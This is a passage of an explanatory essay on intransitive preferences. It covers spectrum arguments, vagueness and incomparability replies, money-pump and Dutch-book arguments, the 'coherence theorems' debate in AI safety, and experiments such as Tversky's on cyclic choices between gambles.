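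Studies of charitable giving show that people often fail to give more when more victims need help. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* argues that these findings have limited relevance to the mildness claim. The studies compare larger and smaller groups with the same problem, whereas the mildness claim compares pains of very different intensities.

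It is also unclear how many people share the verdicts. Temkin's informal polls suggest that nearly everyone does, but in the only relevant study Voorhoeve knew of in 2013, only a minority of participants accepted both principles needed for a conflict with transitivity. That study, by Cowell and colleagues, examined choices about helping different numbers of people.

Distrusting large numbers does not solve every version of the puzzle. Handfield's version starts with one month of torture and ends with a fixed number of years with a mosquito bite, to avoid far-fetched durations. Rachels's nine headaches each last less than a day. Someone who wants to reject the final verdict in these cases needs a different reason.

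### Steps that are nearly right

The baldness puzzle is a sorites argument, which relies on a vague word and a long series of small steps. Qizilbash's *Transitivity and vagueness* (2005) was one of the first papers to use vagueness to answer Temkin and Rachels. As Handfield explains the idea, extra time can make up for a slight drop in intensity if both pains are awful or neither is, but not if the drop takes the pain from awful to not awful. Because "awful" is vague, nobody can say exactly where the pain stops being awful.

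Rachels objects, and Parfit agrees, that losing one hair seems to make no difference, whereas a step in a spectrum argument does seem to make one. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, answers them with an invented relation, on which one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. Suppose we start with an ecstatic pleasure and repeatedly make it slightly weaker and twice as long. Each pleasure seems to outdo the one before, since its total intensity is greater and such a slight change surely can't end the ecstasy. By transitivity, the last pleasure would outdo the first. But the last pleasure is barely noticeable and not ecstatic, so it doesn't outdo the first.

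Each of these steps makes a difference, yet the puzzle clearly results from the vagueness of "ecstatic". On one popular theory, a vague word has many acceptable precise definitions. Suppose there are 100 steps and 100 acceptable definitions of "ecstatic", each with its cut-off at a different step. Each step is correct on 99 of the 100 definitions. Any three steps are all correct on 97 of them, but no definition makes all 100 steps correct. Thomas calls such steps "nearly true", which explains why we can rely on a few of them but not on a long chain.

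Thomas claims only that the structure of a spectrum argument does not rule out that "better" works like "outdoes". He thinks moral vagueness is common, though some philosophers doubt that value can be vague at all.

Handfield prefers to say that some neighbouring experiences are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. One incomparable pair is not enough. Suppose experiences 5 and 6 in the earlier table are incomparable, but all the other verdicts are correct. Then each experience from 6 to 9 is better than the next, 10 is better than 1, and each experience from 1 to 4 is better than the next. By transitivity, 6 is better than 5, which contradicts the assumption that they are incomparable.

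A second gap, between 3 and 4, solves this problem. Experience 6 is still better than 7 to 10 and 1 to 3, and 4 is still better than 5, but no experience in one group is better than any in the other. Nothing in the series is therefore better than 4 or 6, so someone choosing from the whole series should choose one of them and avoid torture.

Handfield imagines a person who refuses to exchange either of two incomparable experiences for the other, even for a small bonus. If the experiences were equally good, the bonus would be reason enough to switch. This person makes an exchange only when the new option is definitely better, which keeps them from ending up with something worse than they started with. Someone who freely exchanged incomparable options could go from option 6 to option 4 and then to option 7, which is worse than option 6.

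Nebel doubts that gaps help with his series of mixed lives. He thinks a bad life must be worse than any comparable life that is not bad. He counts two lives as comparable if they have the same kind of value, even when neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose life A is bad, and life B is either worse than A or in a gap with it. If B were not bad, it would be better than A, which contradicts both possibilities. So B is bad, and by the same reasoning, so is each later life in the series, down to Z. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of gaps would have to say that a bad life is not always worse than a neutral or even a good one.

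A view that appeals to gaps must also explain why people think each step is an improvement. When people compare the genius of Einstein and Bach, they hesitate or disagree, but they nearly all agree about the steps in a spectrum argument. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) explain this agreement in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* by saying that some steps lead to an option that is "almost better".

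On this view, several rankings may be permissible, because nothing determines exactly how to weigh quality against quantity. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking places it higher, and "almost better" if nearly all of them do, but not all.

In their example, people in population A spend their lives listening to Bach. A larger population, B, listens to Strauss, a still larger one, C, listens to the saxophonist Kenny G, and an enormous one, D, listens to the local army band. On every permissible ranking, quality eventually falls so low that the music becomes "muzak", and no increase in numbers can make up for this. The point at which this happens varies between rankings.

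| First population listening to muzak | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| D (army band) | C, B, A, D |
| C (Kenny G) | B, A, D, C |
| B (Strauss) | A, D, C, B |

B is above A in the first two rankings, C is above B in the first and third, and D is above C in the last two. If two out of three rankings count as "nearly all", each population is almost better than the one before it. Yet A is above D in every ranking, so A is simply better than D. This is like a Condorcet cycle, except that the rankings are unanimous about A and D.

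The majorities can be much larger. With n populations and n − 1 rankings built in the same way, each population is above its predecessor in (n − 2)/(n − 1) of the rankings, which is 96% for 26 populations. So "almost better" can form a cycle even when the majorities are very large and every individual ranking is transitive.

Each ranking still has a threshold that no increase in numbers can overcome. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that this is unavoidable if the rankings are complete and transitive and place the last population below the first. Pummer's objection to hypersensitivity therefore applies to each ranking. Pummer considers the version with incomparable options only slightly less implausible than a single threshold. Hájek and Rabinowicz add an explanation of why the steps seem right. They also accept that someone who prefers the vagueness view could use the same model and treat the rankings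 as different ways of making "better" precise.

### A shortcut that could produce the cycle

Voorhoeve (2008), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*, explains the verdicts by how people make comparisons. When two options are similar in one respect but clearly different in another, people often ignore the first respect and decide on the second. Experiences 1 and 2 have similar intensities (10 and 9) but last 2 and 6 years, so the shorter one seems better. The same shortcut applies at all nine steps. Each time, the person ignores a one-point drop in intensity, and together these drops make up the entire difference in intensity between torture and a hangnail.

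Experiences 1 and 10 are not similar in either respect, so the shortcut doesn't apply and intensity matters again. The verdicts form a cycle because the method of comparison changes. Voorhoeve concludes that the verdicts may result from bias, and that the example isn't a good enough reason to allow cycles.

This explanation does not show which verdict is wrong. Someone who multiplied intensity by duration would reach the same nine verdicts about neighbouring experiences without ignoring anything. The steps would then be correct, and the mistake would be the verdict on the extremes. Temkin could also accept that people change how they compare the experiences, but say they are right to because different factors become relevant.

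### Which judgments to discount

Someone who collects judgments about neighbouring options should respond differently depending on which of these answers is correct. If Temkin's verdicts are all correct, the collector need not discount any of them, but should ask about distant pairs directly instead of inferring how experiences 1 and 10 compare from judgments about their neighbours. If Voorhoeve is right that an outcome can depend on the available alternatives, the collector should also record those alternatives.

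If one of the steps is wrong, we may not be able to tell which from how confident people are in each. Every step involves a similar drop in intensity and a similar increase in duration, so the wrong one looks like the rest. The shortcut Voorhoeve describes might even make people more confident, because comparing two options is easier when you ignore one of their differences.

If the verdict on the extremes is wrong, confidence is a particularly bad guide to which judgment to give up, because the collector would have to keep the stepwise judgments and discount the verdict that almost everyone at Temkin's lecture shared.

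If the steps are only nearly true, or the options only almost better, each judgment deserves slightly less weight and conclusions from long chains deserve much less. Hájek and Rabinowicz expect people to hesitate slightly at such steps, and disagreement between labellers could be another sign of them. If equal numbers of labellers held each ranking in the music example, a third of them would reject each step, but none would reject the verdict that A is better than D. With 26 populations, only 4% would reject each step, which the collector might mistake for carelessness, and no step would stand out because the rate would be the same at all of them.

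Handfield's gaps should be easier to find, but only if people are allowed to say that neither option is better, since forcing them to choose would hide the gaps.

Comparing experience 1 with each of the others in turn would show where extra time stops making up for lower intensity, which comparisons between neighbours can't do. Someone who accepts all the verdicts in the table prefers 1 to 2 but 10 to 1, so their preference must change somewhere in between. If their confidence falls anywhere, it is likely to fall there. These comparisons would not prove which verdict is wrong.

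## When can a cycle be turned into a sure loss?

A cycle can be turned into a loss only if the agent owns something, wants to keep its money and acts on its preferences when someone offers a trade. Money-pump arguments describe series of trades that would exploit such an agent, and philosophers disagree about which agents could avoid the loss. A data set containing a cycle doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does a judge that only returns verdicts.

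### Three contracts and a $20 fee

Donald Davidson and two colleagues published the first money pump in 1955. As Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, recounts, a department head charges a certain Mr. S. $25 each time he changes his job offer. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story with a dean who charges $20. There are three contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000
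- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank seems worth $500 each time. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 seems worth more than rank. He starts with A, and the dean offers him one trade after another.

| Trade | Contract he then holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | $0 |
| A for C | C | $20 |
| C for B | B | $40 |
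| B for A | A | $60 |

Mr. S. has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. The argument assumes that:

- Mr. S. accepts any trade for something he prefers, treating each offer as if it were the last.
- The fees are too small to change his mind. He must prefer C minus $20 to A, B minus $40 to C minus $20, and A minus $60 to B minus $40.
- Past trades and payments do not change his preferences.
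- The dean keeps making offers until Mr. S. is back where he started.

Gustafsson argues that an agent can't escape the loss by refusing on principle to pay for trades. He reasons that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another does so by some margin, so there must be a fee small enough that they would still prefer to trade. If no coin is small enough, the dean can charge a small chance of losing one. The dean can also take something other than money, as long as the agent would rather keep it.

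A single fee is enough to produce a sure loss. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020), Mr. S. would pay only for the last trade, so he would end up with A minus $20 when he could have kept A for nothing.

### Seeing the trades coming

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that Mr. S. could see what was happening and stop. Such a person, he wrote, "need not act as if he wore blinders" (quoted in Rabinowicz, *Money Pump with Foresight*). The dean could still exploit him by hiding the later offers, but people with ordinary preferences also lose money to those who know more than they do. The loss therefore counts against the preferences themselves only if Mr. S. knows the whole series in advance.

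Foresight, or backward induction, then protects him. Suppose only the last trade costs $20. At the third offer, he would swap B for A minus $20. At the second, he knows that accepting B would lead to A minus $20, and he prefers to keep C. At the first, he knows he will keep C if he accepts it, and he prefers C to A. So he makes one free trade and stops.

This works because a refusal ends the offers. In the late 1990s Rabinowicz found a pump without this way out. The dean offers a $20 trade exactly three times, repeating any offer that Mr. S. refuses. The outcome depends only on how many trades he makes, as in the table above. With no trades he keeps A, with one he has C minus $20, with two B minus $40, and with three A minus $60. He prefers each of the last three outcomes to the one before it.

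He would therefore accept the final offer, whatever it was. He knows this at the second offer, so he sees that accepting would lead to one more trade in total than refusing, and he prefers that outcome. The same holds at the first offer, where accepting leads to three trades and refusing leads to two. He prefers A minus $60 to B minus $40, so he accepts all three offers and loses $60, even though he foresaw every trade. The argument works for any number of offers, as long as the total fees never reverse his preferences.

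Its weak point is that Mr. S. must predict what he would do after refusing the first offer before he can decide whether to accept it. But refusing is supposed to be irrational, and someone who has just acted irrationally may doubt that he will choose well next time. Rabinowicz suggests that in a short series Mr. S. could dismiss the error as an isolated mistake. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, answers that one mistake may destroy some people's confidence.

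Such doubts can stop the pump. In a version where only the third trade costs money, Gustafsson imagines that Mr. S. expects to end up with B if he refuses the first offer. If he accepts it, he expects to make mistakes later and end up with C. Since he prefers B to C, he should refuse. His expectations are consistent because he predicts mistakes only after accepting, which would itself be irrational.

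Dougherty gives an example that doesn't depend on predictions. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. However much she has, she prefers an extra pint of strawberry to one of vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers her strawberry for her vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. If she accepts all three trades, she has the same three pints and less money. Yet she prefers making each trade to refusing it, whatever she does about the other two. For example, if she refuses only the first, she ends up with two pints of vanilla and one of chocolate, and she would rather have paid to swap one of the vanillas for strawberry.

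This pump works in fewer cases. It does not work on Mr. S., who can hold only one job, or on someone whose preferences become transitive once she has two pints. It also assumes that accepting one trade does not affect whether Jones accepts the next.

### A pump that ends with the first payment

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump requires only a modest kind of foresight and works on indivisible options such as jobs. Mr. S. starts with A and knows all the offers in advance. The decision tree has three branching points:

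- First offer: pay $20 to keep A.
  - If he accepts, the series ends and he has A minus $20.
  - If he refuses, the dean makes the second offer.
- Second offer: swap A for B.
  - If he accepts, the series ends and he has B.
  - If he refuses, the dean makes the third offer.
- Third offer: swap A for C.
  - If he accepts, the series ends and he has C.
  - If he refuses, the series ends and he has A, without having paid anything.

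He would take C at the third offer. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave him with C, and he prefers B, so he would take B. Refusing the first offer would then leave him with B, and he prefers A minus $20. So he pays $20 for a contract he already holds, to stop himself from trading it away later.

In this tree, every choice that is rational for an agent with foresight ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can therefore drop the assumption that Mr. S. would stay rational, and trust himself to do so, after an irrational choice, and assume this only after rational ones.

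Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose it is rational for Mr. S. to refuse the first offer. He then reaches the second offer with his self-trust intact. If it were rational to refuse that too, he would expect to take C at the third offer. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer is not rational, and he would accept B. Refusing the first offer therefore gets him B instead of A minus $20. Since he prefers A minus $20 to B, refusing the first offer is not rational either.

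The same design works for longer cycles. A cycle of n options requires n offers, so a cycle as long as the self-torturer's would require 1,001. The design can also extract larger sums. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a series in which the first offer is to pay $1,000,000.02 to keep A, and each later offer costs one cent less and moves one step around the cycle. The agent pays the million if a one-cent difference never reverses its preferences, however much it is paying. Hardly anyone would keep the same preferences between jobs while paying that much. Gustafsson thinks the amount is unimportant, because paying even a cent for nothing is a sign of irrationality, but the amount would matter to anyone trying to profit from the agent.

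The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a more cautious policy called self-regulation. Roughly, a self-regulating agent avoids, where possible, any move that could lead to an outcome it would not have picked from the full list. Mr. S. would not pick A minus $20 from a list that also contains A, so he refuses the first offer. Gustafsson replies that this refusal is still irrational by the proof above, and he adds a money pump that exploits self-regulating agents.

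In that pump, Mr. S. has a lottery ticket that gives him contract A, B or C, each with a probability of one in three. After the draw, the dean will offer to swap whichever contract he wins for the one he prefers to it, at a cost of $40. He will accept, which will leave him with the same chance of each contract but $40 less. He can avoid this by paying the dean $20 now to go away. Self-regulation can't forbid that payment, because he would not have picked either the $20 loss or the $40 loss from the full list of results, which includes keeping the ticket and making no trades.

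### Sticking to a plan

Mr. S. could instead decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so, keeping A without paying. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, called resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

In the simplest version, Mr. S. turns down C at the third offer although he still prefers it to A. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against a preference that already takes everything into account. The plan made sense as a way to avoid the $20 fee, but at the third offer nobody is asking for $20, and Mr. S. is only choosing between A and C.

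Adopting the plan may make Mr. S. now prefer A to everything else. The pump then fails, but only because his preferences are no longer cyclic. Gustafsson responds similarly to evidence that people do not let themselves be pumped repeatedly. If they escape by revising their preferences, he argues, they have learned the lesson of the argument.

Mr. S. might also commit himself in advance, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast. Gustafsson objects that this gives Mr. S. an option the original problem did not include. Even if he has that option, we can imagine a case in which using it costs too much.

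A subtler reply is that A minus $20 is a different outcome when Mr. S. could have had A for free, which may make him dislike it. Some distinctions like this are reasonable. Levy describes John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice thinks staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. Treating staying at home as a different outcome in each case removes the cycle, as the same approach did in Voorhoeve's rescue case.

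But if every such distinction counted, nobody's preferences could be cyclic. Gustafsson therefore accepts only distinctions that it is rational to care about. He thinks a lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost, which Mr. S. should ignore.

These objections rely heavily on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Defenders of resolute choice can reject this principle and say that the past matters. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can pump a resolute agent, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality applies to each action separately. This dispute matters less to someone who wants to know whether a machine will lose money than it does to philosophers, because a machine that sticks to its plan keeps its money whether or not sticking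 to the plan is rational.

One simple policy is never to take an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. It requires remembering those options, but no detailed plan. Suppose Mr. S. follows it in the three-offer tree. He refuses to pay the $20. He must then refuse B, which is worse than A minus $20, and C, which is worse than B. He keeps A without paying, but he has to turn down C even though he prefers it to A. So the policy can require an agent with a strict cycle to act against its preferences.

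### Ties that hide a cycle

The three-offer tree needs a strict preference at every step. Suppose Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C, but considers C and A equally good. His preferences are intransitive but contain no strict cycle. He has no reason to accept C at the third offer, so the rest of the argument fails.

Gustafsson breaks the tie with a fee. A minus $20 is still better than B, and if C is as good as A, it should be better than A minus $20. Mr. S. therefore prefers B to C, C to A minus $20, and A minus $20 to B. This is a strict cycle, so the three-offer tree can turn it into a sure loss.

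The step from "C is as good as A" to "C is better than A minus $20" assumes a limited form of transitivity, so a critic could reject it. Someone who has no preference between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston might still have none if the Boston trip cost $1. Gustafsson thinks such a person has something more like a gap in their preferences, which requires a different money pump. He also offers a way to avoid the disputed step, using three lotteries whose prizes depend on which of three events occurs.

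| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Lottery 1 has a better prize than lottery 2 in the first two events and an equally good one in the third. Lottery 2 beats lottery 3 in two events and ties in the other, and lottery 3 does the same against lottery 1. If an option that is sometimes better and never worse is preferable, the lotteries form a strict cycle even though the contracts do not.

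### Incomplete preferences and "coherence theorems"

Suppose an agent cannot rank a legal career, A, against a musical one, B, and attaching a small fee to either doesn't change this. A trader could offer the agent B in exchange for A, and then offer A back for B plus $20. An agent that accepted both offers would have its original career and $20 less. But its preferences do not require it to accept either offer, so it may accept the first, refuse the second, and keep B.

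Gustafsson constructs a pump that does force the loss, provided the agent is careful. The agent starts with A, and each acceptance ends the series:

1. Pay $20 to keep A.
2. Pay $40 to keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B minus $20, or refuse and keep A for free.

At the fourth offer, the agent might choose either option. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending up with B minus $20 and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so a careful agent takes B. At the second offer, it has no preference between A minus $40 and B, and might end up with either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks ending up with A minus $40 and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to A minus $20, so a careful agent pays the $20.

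The policy of never taking anything worse than an option already turned down defeats this pump too. Once the agent has refused B, it will not take B minus $20 at the fourth offer, so it can safely refuse every offer and keep A.

Here, unlike in Mr. S.'s case, the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent turns down R because it expects a later option that is no worse. It then faces X and Y, and the policy rules out X because X is worse than R. If Y were worse than X, it would also be worse than R, so both options would be worse than R, contrary to what the agent expected. Y is therefore not worse than X, and the agent can choose Y without acting against its preferences.

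Gustafsson would object that B is no longer available at the fourth offer, the same objection he makes to a similar version of resolute choice. The agent has no preference between A and B minus $20, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking either. This is again the disagreement about Decision-Tree Separability, but the agent now gives up much less by following the policy.

The dispute affects a common argument about advanced AI. An agent maximises expected utility when it gives each outcome a number, weights that number by the outcome's probability and chooses the action with the highest total. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent that does not behave this way is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. They conclude that sufficiently advanced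 AI systems would avoid such losses and will therefore behave as expected-utility maximisers.

Critics reply that no theorem says this. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent has no gaps in its preferences.
- Transitivity: this covers ties as well as strict preferences.
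- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is identical.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gambles between X and Z are better than Y and others are worse.

This theorem is not about losses. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences over outcomes are complete and transitive. An agent with gaps in its preferences satisfies neither theorem's conditions, and the policy above lets it avoid loss without filling those gaps.

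Defenders of the claim can reply that critics demand too much of an informal summary. Every theorem has conditions, and the claim becomes much more accurate once completeness is stated as one of them. Defenders can also prove a weaker result. If an agent names the price it would pay for any change from one situation to another, and a trader can't make money from any loop of changes, then the agent cannot have a strict cycle. But naming a price for every change already assumes that the agent can compare every pair of situations, and having no strict cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility.

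Gustafsson defends the conditions with money pumps, although he calls his case for continuity only "almost a money-pump argument". His pumps have premises that a critic can reject, and his arguments for the other three conditions rely on completeness. His arguments also concern what rationality requires, whereas a prediction about AI concerns what a trained system will do. The case against strict cycles is therefore considerably stronger than the case for full expected-utility maximisation.

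### Dutch books: bets instead of trades

A money pump exploits an agent's preferences, whereas a Dutch book exploits its probabilities. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) follows Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in measuring a person's probability for an event by the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet on it. Someone who would pay or accept $40 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains has a probability of 0.4 for rain.

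De Finetti proved that if someone's prices break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can choose a finite set of bets, each fair at those prices, that together lose the person money whatever happens. Conversely, if the prices obey the laws, no such set exists.

For example, suppose someone thinks their team has a 0.4 probability of winning, 0.3 of drawing, and 0.6 of either winning or drawing. The last number should be 0.7. Each bet below pays its holder $100 if it succeeds.

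| Bet | Paid or received now | Team wins | Team draws | Team loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a bet on a win | −$40 | +$100 | $0 | $0 |
| Buys a bet on a draw | −$30 | $0 | +$100 | $0 |
| Sells a bet on a win or draw | +$60 | −$100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Total, including the price | | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

The bettor's preferences need not contain a cycle between outcomes, since the bettor may simply prefer more money to less. Mr. S., by contrast, can lose money without being uncertain about anything, so correcting his probabilities would not help him. The bookmaker can also offer all three bets at once, while the money pumps above depend on a sequence of choices.

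According to Rabinowicz, both kinds of exploitation work only on someone who decides each issue separately. A bettor who considered the three bets together would see the $10 loss and refuse the package. Mr. S. would also refuse to pay if he could settle the whole series with one binding choice. Settling everything together is usually harder when the offers arrive over time, so Rabinowicz thinks arguments based on sequences are stronger. He interprets them as advice to avoid cycles if you are going to make your decisions one at a time.

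Rabinowicz also doubts that being exploitable proves someone irrational. Suppose a woman has good evidence for a claim but thinks someone may brainwash her tomorrow into doubting it. A bookmaker can sell her a bet on the claim today and buy it back for less tomorrow if she has been brainwashed, with a side bet that she loses if she hasn't. She is certain to lose money, yet her present beliefs are reasonable. Cyclic preferences might also be reasonable, for instance if different factors really do matter in different comparisons.

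David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, thinks a person vulnerable to a Dutch book has two conflicting opinions about the value of the same transaction. He sees the problem as this contradiction rather than the risk of losing money, since "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around".

Gustafsson makes a similar point about cycles. Whichever of the three contracts Mr. S. picked, he would prefer another. Levy objects that preferences between pairs need not determine a choice among three. But even if Mr. S. could choose happily from all three, the money pumps would still work, because the dean never offers him all three at once.

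### How much a cycle costs

The economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum created the money pump index to measure, from ordinary purchases, how large the loss from a cycle could be. It applies when a shopper's purchases imply a cycle, because each time they bought one basket they could have afforded the next one in the loop. The index is the amount a trader could extract by buying each basket at the prices where it was cheaper and reselling it at the prices the shopper paid, divided by the shopper's total spending on those baskets.

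Suppose apples cost $2 and oranges $1 in the first week, and a household buys four apples and one orange for $9. The next week the prices swap, and it buys one apple and four oranges, again for $9. Each week it could have bought the other week's basket for $6. A trader with access to both weeks' prices could therefore buy each basket for $6 and sell it to the household for $9. The trader would make a total profit of $6 on the household's spending of $18, so the index is 33%.

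When Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the index to records of households' food purchases, they found many cycles, but most had a low index. After allowing for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were choosing consistently.

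## How often do one person's choices form a cycle?

Few people seem to have stable cyclic preferences, although researchers disagree about how few. The main evidence comes from experiments in which people choose between the same small gambles many times. People often change their answers when they face a choice again, which can look like a cycle even if their preferences are transitive at every moment. Much of the dispute is about how to tell a changing ranking from a true cycle.

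### Tversky's five gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky designed the best-known experiment, described in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969). It used five gambles, each of which gave either a single prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 (29%) | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 (33%) | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 (38%) | $4.50 | $1.69 |
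| D | 10/24 (42%) | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 (46%) | $4.00 | $1.83 |

At each step, the chance of winning rises by about 4 percentage points and the prize falls by 25 cents. The gambles therefore form a short spectrum in which neighbours differ slightly and the two ends differ more. This spectrum has no terrible end, unlike the one from torture to a hangnail.

Tversky predicted that some people would ignore small differences in probability. Someone who ignores differences below 10 percentage points would choose the larger prize when two gambles are one or two steps apart, and so prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. When the gambles are three or four steps apart, this person would choose the better chance, and so prefer E to A. Theorists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is a semiorder because it treats small differences as ties, and lexicographic because it compares prizes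 only when the chances tie, just as alphabetical order compares second letters only when the first letters match.

With this threshold, five of the ten possible triples are cyclic, the maximum for five options. Someone who noticed every difference in probability would rank the gambles E, D, C, B, A, and someone who ignored them all would rank them A, B, C, D, E. Cycles appear only when a person notices some of the differences and ignores others. The rule resembles the shortcut that Voorhoeve uses to explain people's judgments about long pains.

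Tversky first gave 18 Harvard students a pre-test, in which they chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between A and E. Eight students mostly preferred the gamble with the larger prize in neighbouring pairs but preferred E to A, and only these eight went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, they chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair. The cards showed each gamble's chance of winning as a pie chart without numbers, and after each session the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

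One of the eight chose A over B 15 times out of 20, B over C 17 times, C over D 16 times and D over E 17 times, but chose E over A 17 times. Tversky found statistically significant violations of transitivity in five of the eight. Because he had selected these students for the pattern, five in eight does not estimate the rate for people in general. If none of the ten he screened out had cycles, the rate among all the students would be 5 in 18, or 28%.

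### Changes of mind that look like cycles

The number of cycles in a person's answers is a poor measure of how far the answers are from transitive. Suppose a person ranks 102 options and then reverses a single comparison. This creates one cyclic triple if the two options are two places apart, but 100 if they are first and last, because each of the 100 options in between completes a cycle.

Repeating each question helps, but researchers still need a rule for combining the answers. Tversky used weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if someone chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they must also choose A over C at least half the time.

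A person can break this rule without ever having a cyclic preference. *Transitivity of preferences* gives the example of an adviser who meets her student at the alumni center (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C), always picking the one closest to where she is teaching that day.

| Day | Her ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
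| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |

If the student offers her each pair equally often on each day, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. This breaks weak stochastic transitivity, although her ranking is transitive every day. It is the same pattern as a Condorcet cycle across several judges, with days in place of judges.

The mixture model of preference assumes that a person draws one of several transitive rankings at each choice. Every transitive ranking without ties agrees with either one or two of the three preferences in a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A). The probabilities of these three choices must therefore add up to between 1 and 2 in any mixture of such rankings. Researchers call this condition the triangle inequality.

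The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2, so she passes. A second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, because he chooses A over C 70% of the time. But his probabilities add up to 2.1, which no mixture of transitive rankings can produce.

The difference also matters for money pumps. Someone with a true cycle would accept all three trades in one sitting, but the first adviser would refuse at least one of them on any given day.

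### Testing for a mixture of rankings

*Transitivity of preferences*, by Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober, checked whether mixtures of transitive rankings could explain Tversky's results. Six of his eight students broke the triangle inequality at least once, but only one student's violation was statistically significant.

The student described above was not the one. That student made the five choices in the loop 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% and 85% of the time, which adds up to 410%. A transitive ranking can agree with at most four of the five choices, so no mixture of such rankings can exceed 400%. With 20 answers per pair, chance could easily explain the extra 10 points. In the full test, chance alone would produce a departure at least this large about a third of the time.

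Regenwetter and colleagues also ran an experiment with 18 students, without a pre-test. The students chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of gambles. One set was Tversky's, with prizes in 2007 dollars. The gambles in the second had equal average payouts, and the third offered prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. Only one student violated the triangle inequality significantly, in both of the sets with cash prizes. Even that result could be chance, since the test has a false alarm rate of up to 5%.

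Another student in the experiment produced cycles in 49 of 200 triples, almost exactly the 25% expected from coin flips, yet the student's choices fit the mixture model perfectly. Counting cycles can therefore mislead, but the mixture model is also permissive, because someone who flips a coin at every choice would fit it.

Birnbaum (2011) pointed out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that someone whose answers are always cyclic can also satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a person answers all three questions in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 the reverse. Each of the first three choices has a share of 66%, and their total of 1.98 satisfies the inequality. These shares are almost the same as the adviser's, although every round contains a cycle. Only the totals survive from Tversky's experiment,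 so nobody can check which of these patterns his students' answers followed.

The test can also fail someone whose preferences are transitive. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) imagine a person who always ranks A above B and B above C but sometimes chooses by mistake. The error rate is 5% for A against B and for B against C, but 25% for A against C. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, which breaks the triangle inequality.

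### Asking the same question twice

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, measured how often people make mistakes by asking each question twice in the same session. They assumed that people's true preferences stayed the same throughout, so if someone changed their answer, one of the two answers had to be a mistake. If people make a mistake on a question with probability e each time, they switch answers with probability 2e(1 − e). For example, a switching rate of 32% implies an error rate of 20%.

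Once the error rates are known, repeated cycles are much more informative than single ones. Someone with a transitive ranking who errs on 10% of questions produces a cycle in 9% of triples, as calculated earlier. When asked each question twice, they produce the same cycle both times in less than 0.7% of triples.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez used Tversky's gambles and estimated how many people had a true cycle among A, C and E.

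| How people saw the chances | Number of people | Estimated share with a true cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, similar prizes to Tversky's | 417 | About 5% |
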